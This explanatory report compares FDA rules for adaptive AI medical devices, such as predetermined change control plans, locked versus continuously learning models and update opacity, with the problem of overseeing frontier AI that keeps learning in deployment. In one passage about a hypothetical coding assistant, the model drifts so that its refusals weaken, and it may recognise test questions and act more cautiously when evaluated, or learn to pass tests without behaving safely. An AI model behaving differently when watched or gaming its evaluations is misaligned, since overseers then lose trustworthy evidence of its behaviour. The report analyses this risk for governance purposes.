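# Lessons from adaptive medical device regulation for governing general AI that keeps learning

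## Background: learning medical devices and learning general AI

Under medical device regulation, a public authority decides whether a product for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease may be sold, and monitors it after it goes on sale. In the United States, that authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A growing number of the products it reviews contain software that uses machine learning, a set of techniques for improving a program at a task by training it on data. The manufacturer can retrain this software long after the first sale, and in principle the software can retrain itself while clinicians are using it, so the product a hospital uses next year may differ from the one the regulator examined.

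General-purpose AI raises the same problem. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and people can use it for many tasks its developer did not list. Its responses depend on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Several companies are now working towards continual learning, in which those weights would change repeatedly from new experience while people use the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), lists some ways to oversee such a model, including limits on how far it may drift from the version that evaluators tested, but notes that nobody has fully developed any of them. The FDA has worked on the medical version of the problem since 2019, so its rules are a natural precedent to examine.

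### How the FDA authorizes a device

The process starts from intended use, the purpose for which the FDA authorizes a device. US law defines a device partly by what its maker intends it for, so the FDA can regulate one program and not another with similar code. Congress has excluded software intended for a clinic's administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle or for keeping patient records, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Intended use also determines what the maker has to test. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its main guidance on AI devices that change, the FDA asks for test data that represent the patients and settings the maker has named, generally from several sites that supplied none of the training data. Offering a device to a new kind of user can require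 a new application. The trade publication Healthcare Dive relays an FDA example of a program that analyzes images of skin lesions to help primary care providers with diagnosis. Its maker would need a new application before offering it directly to patients.

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers of devices in all three classes have basic duties, such as registering the business and reporting adverse events. The class largely determines which route to market a maker takes. Under the 510(k) route, the usual one for moderate-risk devices, the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to a device already lawfully on sale. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor and lets the FDA write special controls for the new type. Premarket approval,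 the route for high-risk devices, requires the maker to develop clinical evidence for the device itself.

Nearly all AI medical devices have entered the US market through comparison with an earlier product. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, an FDA Law Blog analysis of the agency's list in July 2025, reports that 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices, or 96%, took the 510(k) route. That route requires an earlier product with the same purpose, which usually exists in radiology, where AI devices are common.

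The FDA's list of AI-based medical devices, which begins in 1995, has only ten entries for its first decade, compared with 253 for 2024 alone. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service put the total at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running log of the device center's announcements, records a further update on September 4, and The Medical Futurist, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), counts 1,614 devices on the updated list. None of them uses generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and includes the large language models behind chatbots. The closest so far is a patient-facing generative application from the company RecovryAI, which received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation in March 2026, but that designation does not give permission to sell. The agency's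 long experience with AI is therefore with narrow products.

### Frozen and adaptive devices

The FDA's scheme for regulating medical devices developed around products that stay the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use; a manufacturer that wants to change it significantly generally has to apply again.

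This scheme suits a frozen version well. A frozen version is a release whose model does not change in use, which device regulators call "locked". One FDA example is intensive care software that reads a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm at the onset of instability. If the software is frozen, it uses the same rule to turn readings into alarms on every ward until the maker issues an update. It would be adaptive if it retrained itself on each ward's patients and began using the result without anyone's approval. The FDA's guidance covers both cases. It calls automatic modification "continuous learning" and distinguishes it from manual modification, in which a person reviews or decides on the change before it takes effect.

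The FDA first proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP, or change plan) in a discussion paper of April 2019. The plan is a document, approved with a device, that lists later changes the maker may make without a new application. Congress put the idea into law on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to devices with or without AI. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. It reissued the final guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers all three routes to market. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

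The statute still relies on the frozen version when a company takes the 510(k) route and names as its predecessor a device that has a change plan. The company must compare its product with the predecessor as the FDA first authorized it, before any change under the plan. Otherwise, each new device could be compared with one that had already changed, and small differences might add up over several generations.

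Nearly all authorized AI devices are frozen, so there is little record of how devices that keep learning perform. In November 2024, Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official responsible for digital health, told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorized any adaptive AI devices. A month later, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as locked. The FDA does not appear to have announced any adaptive devices since. The law firm Katten's account of the FDA's most recent discussion paper, from August 2026, still lists continuous learning in deployed devices among the complexities that monitoring would have to address. Device makers have experience with change plans, because the FDA has authorized them under all three routes. Regulators also have a definition and a written procedure for devices that change themselves during use, but there is no public record of how either works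 in practice.

### How general AI changes after release

Developers also freeze frontier models before release. They train a model, fix its weights and evaluate the fixed version, and later conversations with users do not change the weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues define this condition formally in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They write z(s,t) for the internal state of a system after turn t of session s, which may include its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a fully frozen system, z(s,t) always equals its starting value z(0,0), so the distribution depends only on x, and evaluators test the same system that every later user will use. Almost no current product is fully frozen in this sense, because even an ordinary chatbot takes earlier turns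 of a conversation into account, though that effect disappears when the session ends.

The mildest lasting changes leave a model's weights alone. A developer can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to a new tool, such as a browser or a company database. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter article from the summer of 2026, reports that some products now revise their own instructions after analyzing records of past work, with a person approving each revision. These changes are easy to make and reverse, but they can give a model new abilities. A model that could only describe how to send a payment can send one once it has the right tool, even though its weights haven't changed.

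Major chatbots already have saved memory. The product keeps notes from earlier sessions in a separate store and feeds the relevant ones to the model, which is how a chatbot can recall a returning user's name. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as a level of continual learning because the system's behavior now depends on its history. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes in the model's weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That difference bears directly on regulation. The narrower usage also fits the comparison with medical devices better, since a device is adaptive if its model changes, not if it keeps a file on each patient.

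Another way to update a model is to release a named new version. The developer gathers feedback, then trains, evaluates and releases a successor. With a name such as GPT-4-0613, which refers to one dated release of an older OpenAI model, an evaluator knows exactly which model a test result describes. This approach is the closest match to ordinary device practice. However, it depends on developers being disciplined about naming new versions, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complains that companies disclose little about how often they update the models behind their products.

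Frequent retraining on user data still produces distinct versions of a model, but each is in use for less time. In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor described using its users' interactions to produce a new checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, of its Composer model every five hours. Baseten, which sells infrastructure for training and running models, also reports that its customers have continually trained models in production. Each checkpoint can still be a frozen version in the regulator's sense, but no outside body could complete an FDA-style review of it before the next one replaced it.

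The most far-reaching change gives each user or organization its own weights, or lets the weights change as the model works. Evaluators then no longer have a single model to test, because copies that start out identical diverge as different people use them for different tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every copy after every step. Commercial interest is still strong. The start-up Engram wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as a long-serving employee does, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an investor's interview with Engram's founders. Baseten says it wants one product to serve hundreds of distinct models across its users, but has not yet reached that goal.

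As of late 2026, altered instructions, added tools, saved memory and named versions are routine in commercial products. Rapid retraining on user data is also in commercial use, most clearly in coding. Frontier models whose weights change during use remain a research aim. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, this is because computer scientists have worked on the capacity for years without making it robust enough to build into a large language model. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 start-ups with some form of learning from use at the core of their business, but expects routine weight updates to arrive first in high-volume work with clear feedback. Fortune (2026) reported in February that two senior people at large laboratories, Jerry Tworek of OpenAI and David Silver of Google DeepMind, had left to found their own companies, which it placed among a group of new labs pursuing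 continuous learning.

### What continual learning can do so far

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026) measures this effect. The researchers wrote invented facts one at a time into a model from the openly available Qwen3 family, each time starting from the model altered by the previous writes. After twenty writes, a model trained on repeated statements of each fact correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts. With varied examples for each fact instead, the figure was 46%. Whichever training method the researchers chose, the training text for the later writes determined how much of the earlier material survived.

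That is a large gain from a simple change in the data, but the model was still wrong on more than half the questions after only twenty facts. A product learning from its customers would have to absorb far more. In the same experiments, traces of a "forgotten" fact remained in the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers, even when the model no longer produced the fact. A tester who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

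Google has tried changing the design of the model instead. Its Titans architecture, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger core. The module updates its own weights in real time when it receives surprising input, while the core stays frozen. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, arranges a model in fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that stay stable. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard language-model designs on a number of benchmarks, as the AI publication Transformer reports in *Teaching AI to learn*. But HOPE had only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, while a leading Google model of the time had an estimated trillion. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".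 The benchmarks also did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings, which is much of what a business would want it for.

Learning from users is also difficult because they do not always know whether they received the right result. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), from November, studies when a small language model improves and when it decays as it learns on the job from simulated users' feedback. In one setting, the simulated shopper knows how each purchase turned out. In another, a simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, and so may be satisfied with an agent that has entered the wrong information. The intensive care monitor can learn from more reliable feedback, since clinicians can establish afterwards whether the patient became unstable.

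Forgetting can make a model less safe as well as less useful. The training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing protects it from later updates. A model could lose some of that training without any attack, just by learning from many users who object to a refusal for legitimate reasons.

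### Generative AI and the limits of the device system

The FDA has begun to address part of this problem in medical devices. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public and no new rules. The FDA suggested assessing these devices in a way that draws on how physicians train and qualify, then monitoring them in proportion to risk. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA acknowledges in the paper that methods designed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a commentary by a device regulation specialist, identifies a related gap in the quality rules that manufacturers follow. Those rules call for renewed verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device may change continuously, or its performance may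 drift, without a distinct modification to trigger verification.

A medical chatbot would reach the FDA with a stated intended use, a patient population and clinicians who can judge many of its answers. A frontier model has no such limits. The same model may draft contracts and repair software, and its developer may not have planned for either task in particular. Intended use determines what a device maker tests, which earlier product it uses for comparison and when a change requires a new application. If general AI has no equivalent, the rest of the device regulation system may not carry over intact, which raises the question of which parts depend on features that general AI lacks.

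## Frozen versions and what depends on them

Medical devices have a frozen version, which general AI may soon lack. Device regulation relies on that version for several separate purposes, and a model that learned in use would not stop serving all of them at once.

### What a fixed version makes possible

The most basic reason to freeze a version is to make a test result describe the product in use. *FDA's AI White Paper*, the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the agency's 2019 discussion paper, describes a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input. If a manufacturer runs a locked mammogram-reading program on several thousand archived images and records which cancers it misses, the copy in a hospital would miss the same cancers on the same images. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the hospital's patients and scanners resemble those in the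 test. A frozen chatbot's answers can still differ between runs because it usually chooses its words partly at random, but an evaluator can estimate the fixed probabilities behind them by repeating the question.

A fixed version also lets investigators trace a harm. Most devices sold in the United States carry a unique identifier, and federal regulations (eCFR) require part of it to identify the version or model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes that require use of a new device identifier* (2013), a maker must assign a new identifier when a change produces a new version. If patients are harmed, an investigator can check whether the cases began with a particular version and which hospitals still use it.

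Clinicians benefit in a less formal way. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) describes how people who repeatedly use a machine learning system build a mental model of it, and so learn when to accept its output. He cites Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that updates disrupted these mental models. The joint accuracy of human and machine fell sharply and recovered only as users adjusted to the new version.

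Finally, frozen versions allow rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version after a bad update. The maker can do this only if it has kept a copy that still works.

### What fails first when a model learns in use

The link between the test and the product fails first. After a single update, the product runs on weights nobody has tested, even if the model's behavior has hardly changed. The developer can still trace a harm as long as it records every update and knows which user had which weights, but that becomes impractical if updates arrive every few minutes or each customer has a different copy. Users' sense of when to trust the system lasts until the system changes on a case that matters to them, and they may not notice the change. The ability to go back to an earlier version lasts longest, because a saved copy stays the same as the live model learns.

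In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worked through the first of these failures using an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It then learns from users who accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes more knowledgeable about attacks than it was during testing. Its refusals also weaken because it learns from annoyed developers who are trying to finish their work. It may also develop evaluation awareness, learning to recognize the formal, systematic style of test questions and behaving more cautiously in response.

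Testing CodeBot continuously would not entirely solve the problem. If CodeBot also learns from the test conversations, it may learn to pass tests instead of to behave safely. The developer could keep those conversations out of the training data, but only if it can tell outside evaluators from ordinary users, and evaluators often have good reason to look like ordinary users.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues all of this without reporting any experiments. Its central point hardly needs one, since a test of one set of weights does not by itself establish how another set behaves. How far and how fast a model would drift is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. The Qwen3 experiments described earlier measured only how well a model recalled invented facts, not whether it still refused dangerous requests.

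The proposed remedies are at a similar stage. One is a limit on drift, which would trigger a new evaluation once a model had moved a set distance from the tested version. It is hard to find a measure of distance that tracks behavior. Hatherley notes that even minor updates can change a system's behavior dramatically, and that reordering the training data can produce a substantially different model, so a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in the answers. Detailed logs of what the model learned would help investigators after an incident but would not prevent one. A developer could also freeze the components that hold the safety behavior and let the others learn, but the learning components would still affect each answer, so this might not keep refusals intact. Continuous certification, in which regulators watch the model's behavior in real time, would require an authority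 with permanent access to the developer's systems.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful about inspecting a model's internal workings. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check after each batch of updates that they were still there. It might detect a weakening before any behavioral test did. But current methods describe a model that isn't changing, and mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns do not yet exist.

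### Update opacity

Even when every version of a system is frozen, users can lose track of how it behaves when one version replaces another. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a system cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's details into a diagnostic program and accept its answer, then, after an update, get a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same details. The doctor cannot tell whether the program has become better or worse. If two hospitals let their copies learn separately, a doctor who works at both can get different diagnoses for the same details on a single day.

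A Norwegian study indicates how often such disagreements occur. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on the same 117,709 screening examinations. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at those screenings. The old version gave 642 of them the top score and the new version 689. This was a clear improvement, but 11 cancers lost the top score while 58 gained it. Another 200 cancers came to light only after a screening that had not found them. Among these, the number of top scores went from 90 to 89, even though almost a quarter of the cases changed, with 23 rising to the top score and 24 falling from it.

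One way to quantify this is the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues, which Hatherley discusses as a possible remedy. With h1 for the old version and h2 for the new one, the score is

C = (cases that both h1 and h2 get right) / (cases that h1 gets right).

If a top score counts as the right answer for a cancer, the Norwegian figures give C = 631/642, or 98%, for cancers found at screening, and 66/90, or 73%, for those found later. A developer could refuse to release any update with C below a chosen value, but a higher C tends to limit how much an update can improve the system overall. The formula also needs an accepted right answer, which even medicine sometimes lacks. Sepsis, for example, has no universally agreed definition or test.

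Other remedies help less. Tools that explain a model's output usually explain only the current version. A developer could issue an "update card" describing what had changed, but Hatherley considers this infeasible for a system that changes every other day. Cursor already updates its model far more often than that. Where possible, Hatherley prefers simpler models whose reasoning people can follow. Such models may suit a device with one narrow task, but none can currently replace a large language model.

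A fair objection is that human experts also change their minds without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that one expert affects far fewer decisions than a widely used system. The first reply is weaker for chatbots, which will answer such questions fluently but not necessarily accurately. The second is stronger for them, because one update to a popular chatbot can reach millions of people.

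If users cannot understand every change, a developer has to decide which ones to tell them about. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a rule. Before release, the provider chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and decides which ranges of values count as acceptable. Write m(t) for the list of measurements at time t. If an update moves m(t) out of the acceptable range, the provider must escalate, for example by withdrawing the update or seeking a new assessment. If m(t) stays within the range, the provider still has to tell users about the update whenever

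Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε,

where t₀ is the time of release, Δ measures how far the two lists differ and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. In the simplest version, Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Because the comparison is always with the original release, a long series of small changes can eventually trigger a disclosure even if none of them would do so alone.

Their example is a program that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. After a firmware upgrade on the hospital's scanners, the provider retrains the program. Average accuracy improves slightly, but the program now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Under the rule, the program displays a short notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and auditors receive a fuller record. Without the notice, a doctor might make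 a bad decision four days after the update, unaware that anything had changed. The provider could show that the program had stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital could show that it had trained its staff, so neither would clearly be responsible.

The stroke program is hypothetical, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each case. The rule can detect only changes that the provider measures. If no measurement covers elderly patients separately, Δ may stay small even when their treatment changes. The provider of a stroke program can manage this risk because it knows roughly which groups of patients matter, but the developer of a general model would have to choose measurements for uses it has not foreseen.

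### What would have to stay fixed

It is fairly clear what the manufacturer of a mammogram program has to freeze. This is less clear for general AI, which reaches users as part of a larger system. The system's instructions, tools, saved memory, filters and serving software can all change while the model's weights stay the same. Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and they can block something today that they let through yesterday. Serving software sends each request to a suitable machine and converts the model's calculations into text.

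Faults in serving software alone can noticeably change how a model behaves. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first, introduced on August 5, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to a peak of 16% on August 31. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, a program that prepares code for a particular chip. It sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail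 in the next.

Anthropic attributed the problems to these faults alone. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. When complaints rose on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. Those users could notice a decline partly because they remembered how the model had behaved before. If the weights had also been changing every day, users would have had no steady baseline, and engineers would have had one more possible cause to rule out.

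Deliberate changes can have similar effects. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another run of complaints to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. A change meant to speed up old sessions contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The company also added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. That instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew it after four days. The weights had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out, so an inspector who compared only the weights would have found no difference.

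A developer that wanted to freeze a general AI system would therefore have to fix its instructions, filters and serving software along with its weights. The system could still change, because outside websites change and users expect memory to grow. The hardware matters too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimizations, so any change to the infrastructure needs checking on all of them. A developer probably can't freeze a commercial chatbot completely, but it can record the state of each part when it runs a test.

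### The cost of keeping a model fixed

A frozen model can also become less accurate as the world changes. Hatherley's examples include a hospital replacing its records software, a neighborhood's population changing, and a celebrity's diagnosis prompting many more people to seek tests for a rare condition. The model would still give the same answers to the same inputs, but the new inputs no longer resemble the data it learned from.

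*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports a clear measurement of this effect. The researchers ran a single version of Mia, a commercial program that judges whether a woman should return for further tests after a mammogram, on three years of images from a Scottish screening service. During that period, the service upgraded the software on four of its five X-ray machines. Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The first human reader's monthly recall rate changed little: it was 3.8–6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5–7.9% after it. The study used old records, so it did not affect anyone's care, but a clinic relying on Mia would have faced about three times as many recalls even though the program had not changed.

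Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar shift with a Google system in London. They had used data from 2016 to set its threshold for recalling a woman, then ran it in 2023 without letting it influence care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at another, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The system's underlying ability to distinguish cancers from healthy images had not deteriorated, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10% after the researchers adjusted the threshold.

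In both cases, the fix was a new threshold, which a manufacturer can test and release as a distinct version. Neither program had to learn continuously. These studies are good evidence that frozen models need updates, but weak evidence that models should update themselves. Not every frozen model decays, either. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) treats decline as a risk, not a certainty. It cites Vela and colleagues, who found a decline in 91% of 128 pairs of model and dataset across several fields, but cautions that this figure does not predict how many pathology tools will get worse.

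General AI becomes outdated in a more obvious way. If CodeBot's training ended in January, its training data doesn't cover a software library released in March, and it may repeat a mistake on a team's code even after many corrections. Its developer can supply the new library's documentation through search, and the team's preferences through saved notes, without changing any weights. This makes frozen weights less of a limitation, but more of the system's behavior then depends on parts that can still change.

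### A weaker rule

A more modest requirement could apply even to a model that keeps learning. Developers would freeze, label and keep a copy of the model for each evaluation. The live model could go on changing while evaluators tested the frozen copy. The label would have to cover the instructions, filters, tools and serving software as well as the weights, along with the contents of the model's memory during the test.

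The rules on device identifiers are a useful precedent for the label, but they assume that a maker can tell when a change has produced a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a continually learning model has no natural boundary between versions. It could count as a new version after a million interactions, or after ten million. Labeling whatever the evaluators tested avoids having to choose a cutoff.

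With a saved copy, researchers could give the old and new models the same questions, as Larsen and colleagues did with mammograms, and look for changes that nobody had thought to measure at the time. The developer would also have a tested version to return to. Tests on the copy could not show how the live model behaves today, so each result would need an expiry date, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls a validity horizon. Choosing that date would require knowing roughly how quickly the model was changing. If each customer had separate weights, the saved copy might be only their common starting point. An investigator tracing a harm would then also need a record of what the affected customer's model had learned since.

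## How a medical device gets permission to change in advance

A frozen device still needs updates, as the Scottish and London mammography studies showed. If the manufacturer submits a change plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to file a new application for each one.

### What section 515C allows

A maker that significantly changes a medical device usually has to file a new 510(k), or a supplement to its original application if the device went through premarket approval. Section 515C, the law behind change plans, lets the maker skip this filing if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorized. The change must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predecessor. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes, require labeling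 for safe use as the device changes, and require the maker to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. For lesser changes, the maker just keeps a record in its quality system, its internal procedures for designing, making and modifying products. Plans are optional. Officials explained in an FDA webinar for industry, *Final Guidance* (2025), that a maker without a plan can still apply for each change separately.

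The FDA authorizes a plan only if it is satisfied with every change in it. If problems remain, the FDA can authorize the device alone once the maker has withdrawn the plan. After authorization, the FDA treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so the maker generally has to submit a new application to revise it.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices describes what a plan should contain. The FDA Group (2025) reported in *RA/QA News Roll* that the August 2025 reissue removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December 2024 text had, for example, taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order. The substance appears unchanged. According to the law firm Knobbe's summary, the reissued guidance asks for the same three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA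 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it still has a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

### The description of modifications

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, gives a reason for it and specifies how the changed device should perform. These changes form the plan's change envelope, the set of changes it permits. Each change has to be specific enough to test. A plan to reduce false alarms by retraining on more data of the same kind could qualify, but a promise that the software will improve with experience would not.

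The FDA gives examples of changes that may be suitable. A maker might retrain its model on new data to make it more accurate. It might make an image-reading program compatible with another company's scanner, or add a limited new input such as the patient's age. It might also tune the device for a subgroup of the device's existing patients, once the maker has collected enough data on that subgroup.

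None of these changes alters the device's intended use. The FDA generally also expects a plan not to change the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the maker offers the device. It believes that for most such changes, it would be difficult to tell in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective. It allows some exceptions, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional component.

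The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes, so that the agency can review them efficiently. A short list also limits the number of possible versions of the device. If a maker can adopt or skip each change independently, n changes allow 2ⁿ versions, so five changes allow 32 and ten allow 1,024. The maker has to explain how the changes will affect one another, but it can't realistically test every combination of a long list.

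The description also includes how often the maker expects to update the device. A device updated once a year or less is essentially frozen between releases. At the other extreme, the FDA's guidance allows for a device that changes continuously as it adapts to new data.

### The modification protocol

The modification protocol is the part of a change plan that explains how the maker will train, test, accept and release each change. The FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA also suggests a table that links every planned change to a method for each part. Several changes might share one update procedure but need different tests.

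Data management covers the new cases the maker will use for training and testing. The maker explains where it will collect them and how closely the patients will resemble those the device serves. It also defines the reference standard, the accepted right answer used to score the device's output. For the intensive care monitor, a panel of clinicians might use the full record to decide whether a patient had become unstable. The FDA would then ask how many clinicians took part, what information they had and how they settled disagreements.

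The maker also has to keep the test data away from its developers, because a model that has learned from its test cases will score better on them than on new patients. Even if developers see only the scores, they can gradually fit a model to a test set they reuse, so the FDA asks makers that reuse test data how they will prevent this. It also asks what controls would stop someone from adding or deleting data to manipulate the model. That risk would be greater for a product that learned directly from its users.

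For retraining, the maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the retraining. The trigger might be a certain quantity of new data, a fixed interval or evidence that incoming data have drifted. If the maker retrains only one part of the software, it has to explain how it will protect the others.

For performance evaluation, the maker sets the pass marks before it has a retrained model to test. It specifies the study design, measurements and statistical tests, and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The tests must also cover performance that the change was not meant to affect, since a program that detects more tumors may also flag more healthy people. If a new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

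In the update procedures, the maker explains how it will install the new version, check safety features such as alarms afterwards, and tell users about differences in performance. The labeling should describe the version the user has, without mentioning changes still to come. The FDA also suggests that makers consider whether they need criteria for rolling back an update. Another of its suggested questions, relevant to update opacity, is whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data through the updated model and tell anyone if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way.

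The FDA says it wants the maker to generate the same information it would have submitted in a new application, and to keep it on file. The maker therefore still tests each update, but the FDA no longer examines the results before release. The FDA approves the test methods and pass marks in advance, and the maker judges whether each update has met them. This saves a lot of time, but it works only if the pass marks measure what matters and the maker applies them honestly.

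### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the maker explains why the planned tests are enough to control the risks of the planned changes. The maker compares the device after each individual change with the version the FDA authorized. The maker then discusses the benefits and risks of that change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the protocol would keep the device safe and effective.

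The maker then has to consider the changes together. For example, suppose it plans to retrain an X-ray program to find more misplaced feeding tubes and also plans to make the program compatible with new X-ray machines. Each change might pass its own test, but the retrained model might do worse on images from the new machines. The maker has to discuss such interactions, the cumulative effect of all the changes and any effects on the device's other software or hardware.

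The maker writes this assessment before making any of the changes, so it is partly a prediction. The prediction can be fairly good if the changes are few and the device has one job. An unexpected effect that the protocol's tests don't cover could still go unnoticed until the device is in use.

### One proposed change, step by step

Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the maker checks each proposed change against it. If the plan lists the change and the maker has followed the protocol, which includes passing the tests, the maker can release the change and record it in its quality system.

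If the plan does not list the change, the maker works out under the ordinary rules whether the change is significant enough to need a new application. If the plan lists the change but the maker has not followed the protocol, the change will probably need a new application, because only significant changes belong in a plan. Releasing the change anyway can bring legal penalties.

The FDA illustrates this process with the hypothetical intensive care monitor. Its maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, but without missing many more patients who really are unstable. The monitor's sensitivity is the share of real episodes of instability that it detects. Write y for the sensitivity of the original device and z for the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that the test will accept. The maker can release the retrained version if the false-alarm rate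 falls significantly and

sensitivity of the retrained version > y − z,

allowing for statistical uncertainty. The FDA uses letters in its example but wants specific values in a real plan wherever possible. If y were 90% and z were two percentage points, the maker would have to show that the retrained monitor detected more than 88% of episodes. Because the comparison is with the original device, the maker could not give up another two points with every update.

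If the retrained monitor passes, the maker updates the labeling with the new performance, informs users, documents the change and releases it. It does not need a new application, because the plan listed the change and the maker followed the agreed method.

The FDA then considers a different result. The maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity, but testing shows the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before. However, the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's indications for use, the maker needs a new application, because the plan did not include prediction or any method for testing it.

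This is a reasonable place to draw the line, because predicting instability needs a different test from detecting it. An ordinary alarm is correct if the patient is unstable when it sounds. To score an early warning, the maker would have to decide how far ahead a prediction should count, and how to score a warning that leads a nurse to treat a patient who then never becomes unstable. Good results on the original test would not settle either question.

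In the FDA's example, the maker needs to file a new application because it wants to make a new claim. The example does not cover a maker that notices the new ability but chooses not to advertise it, or one that never notices it, which could easily happen if the protocol tests only for onset.

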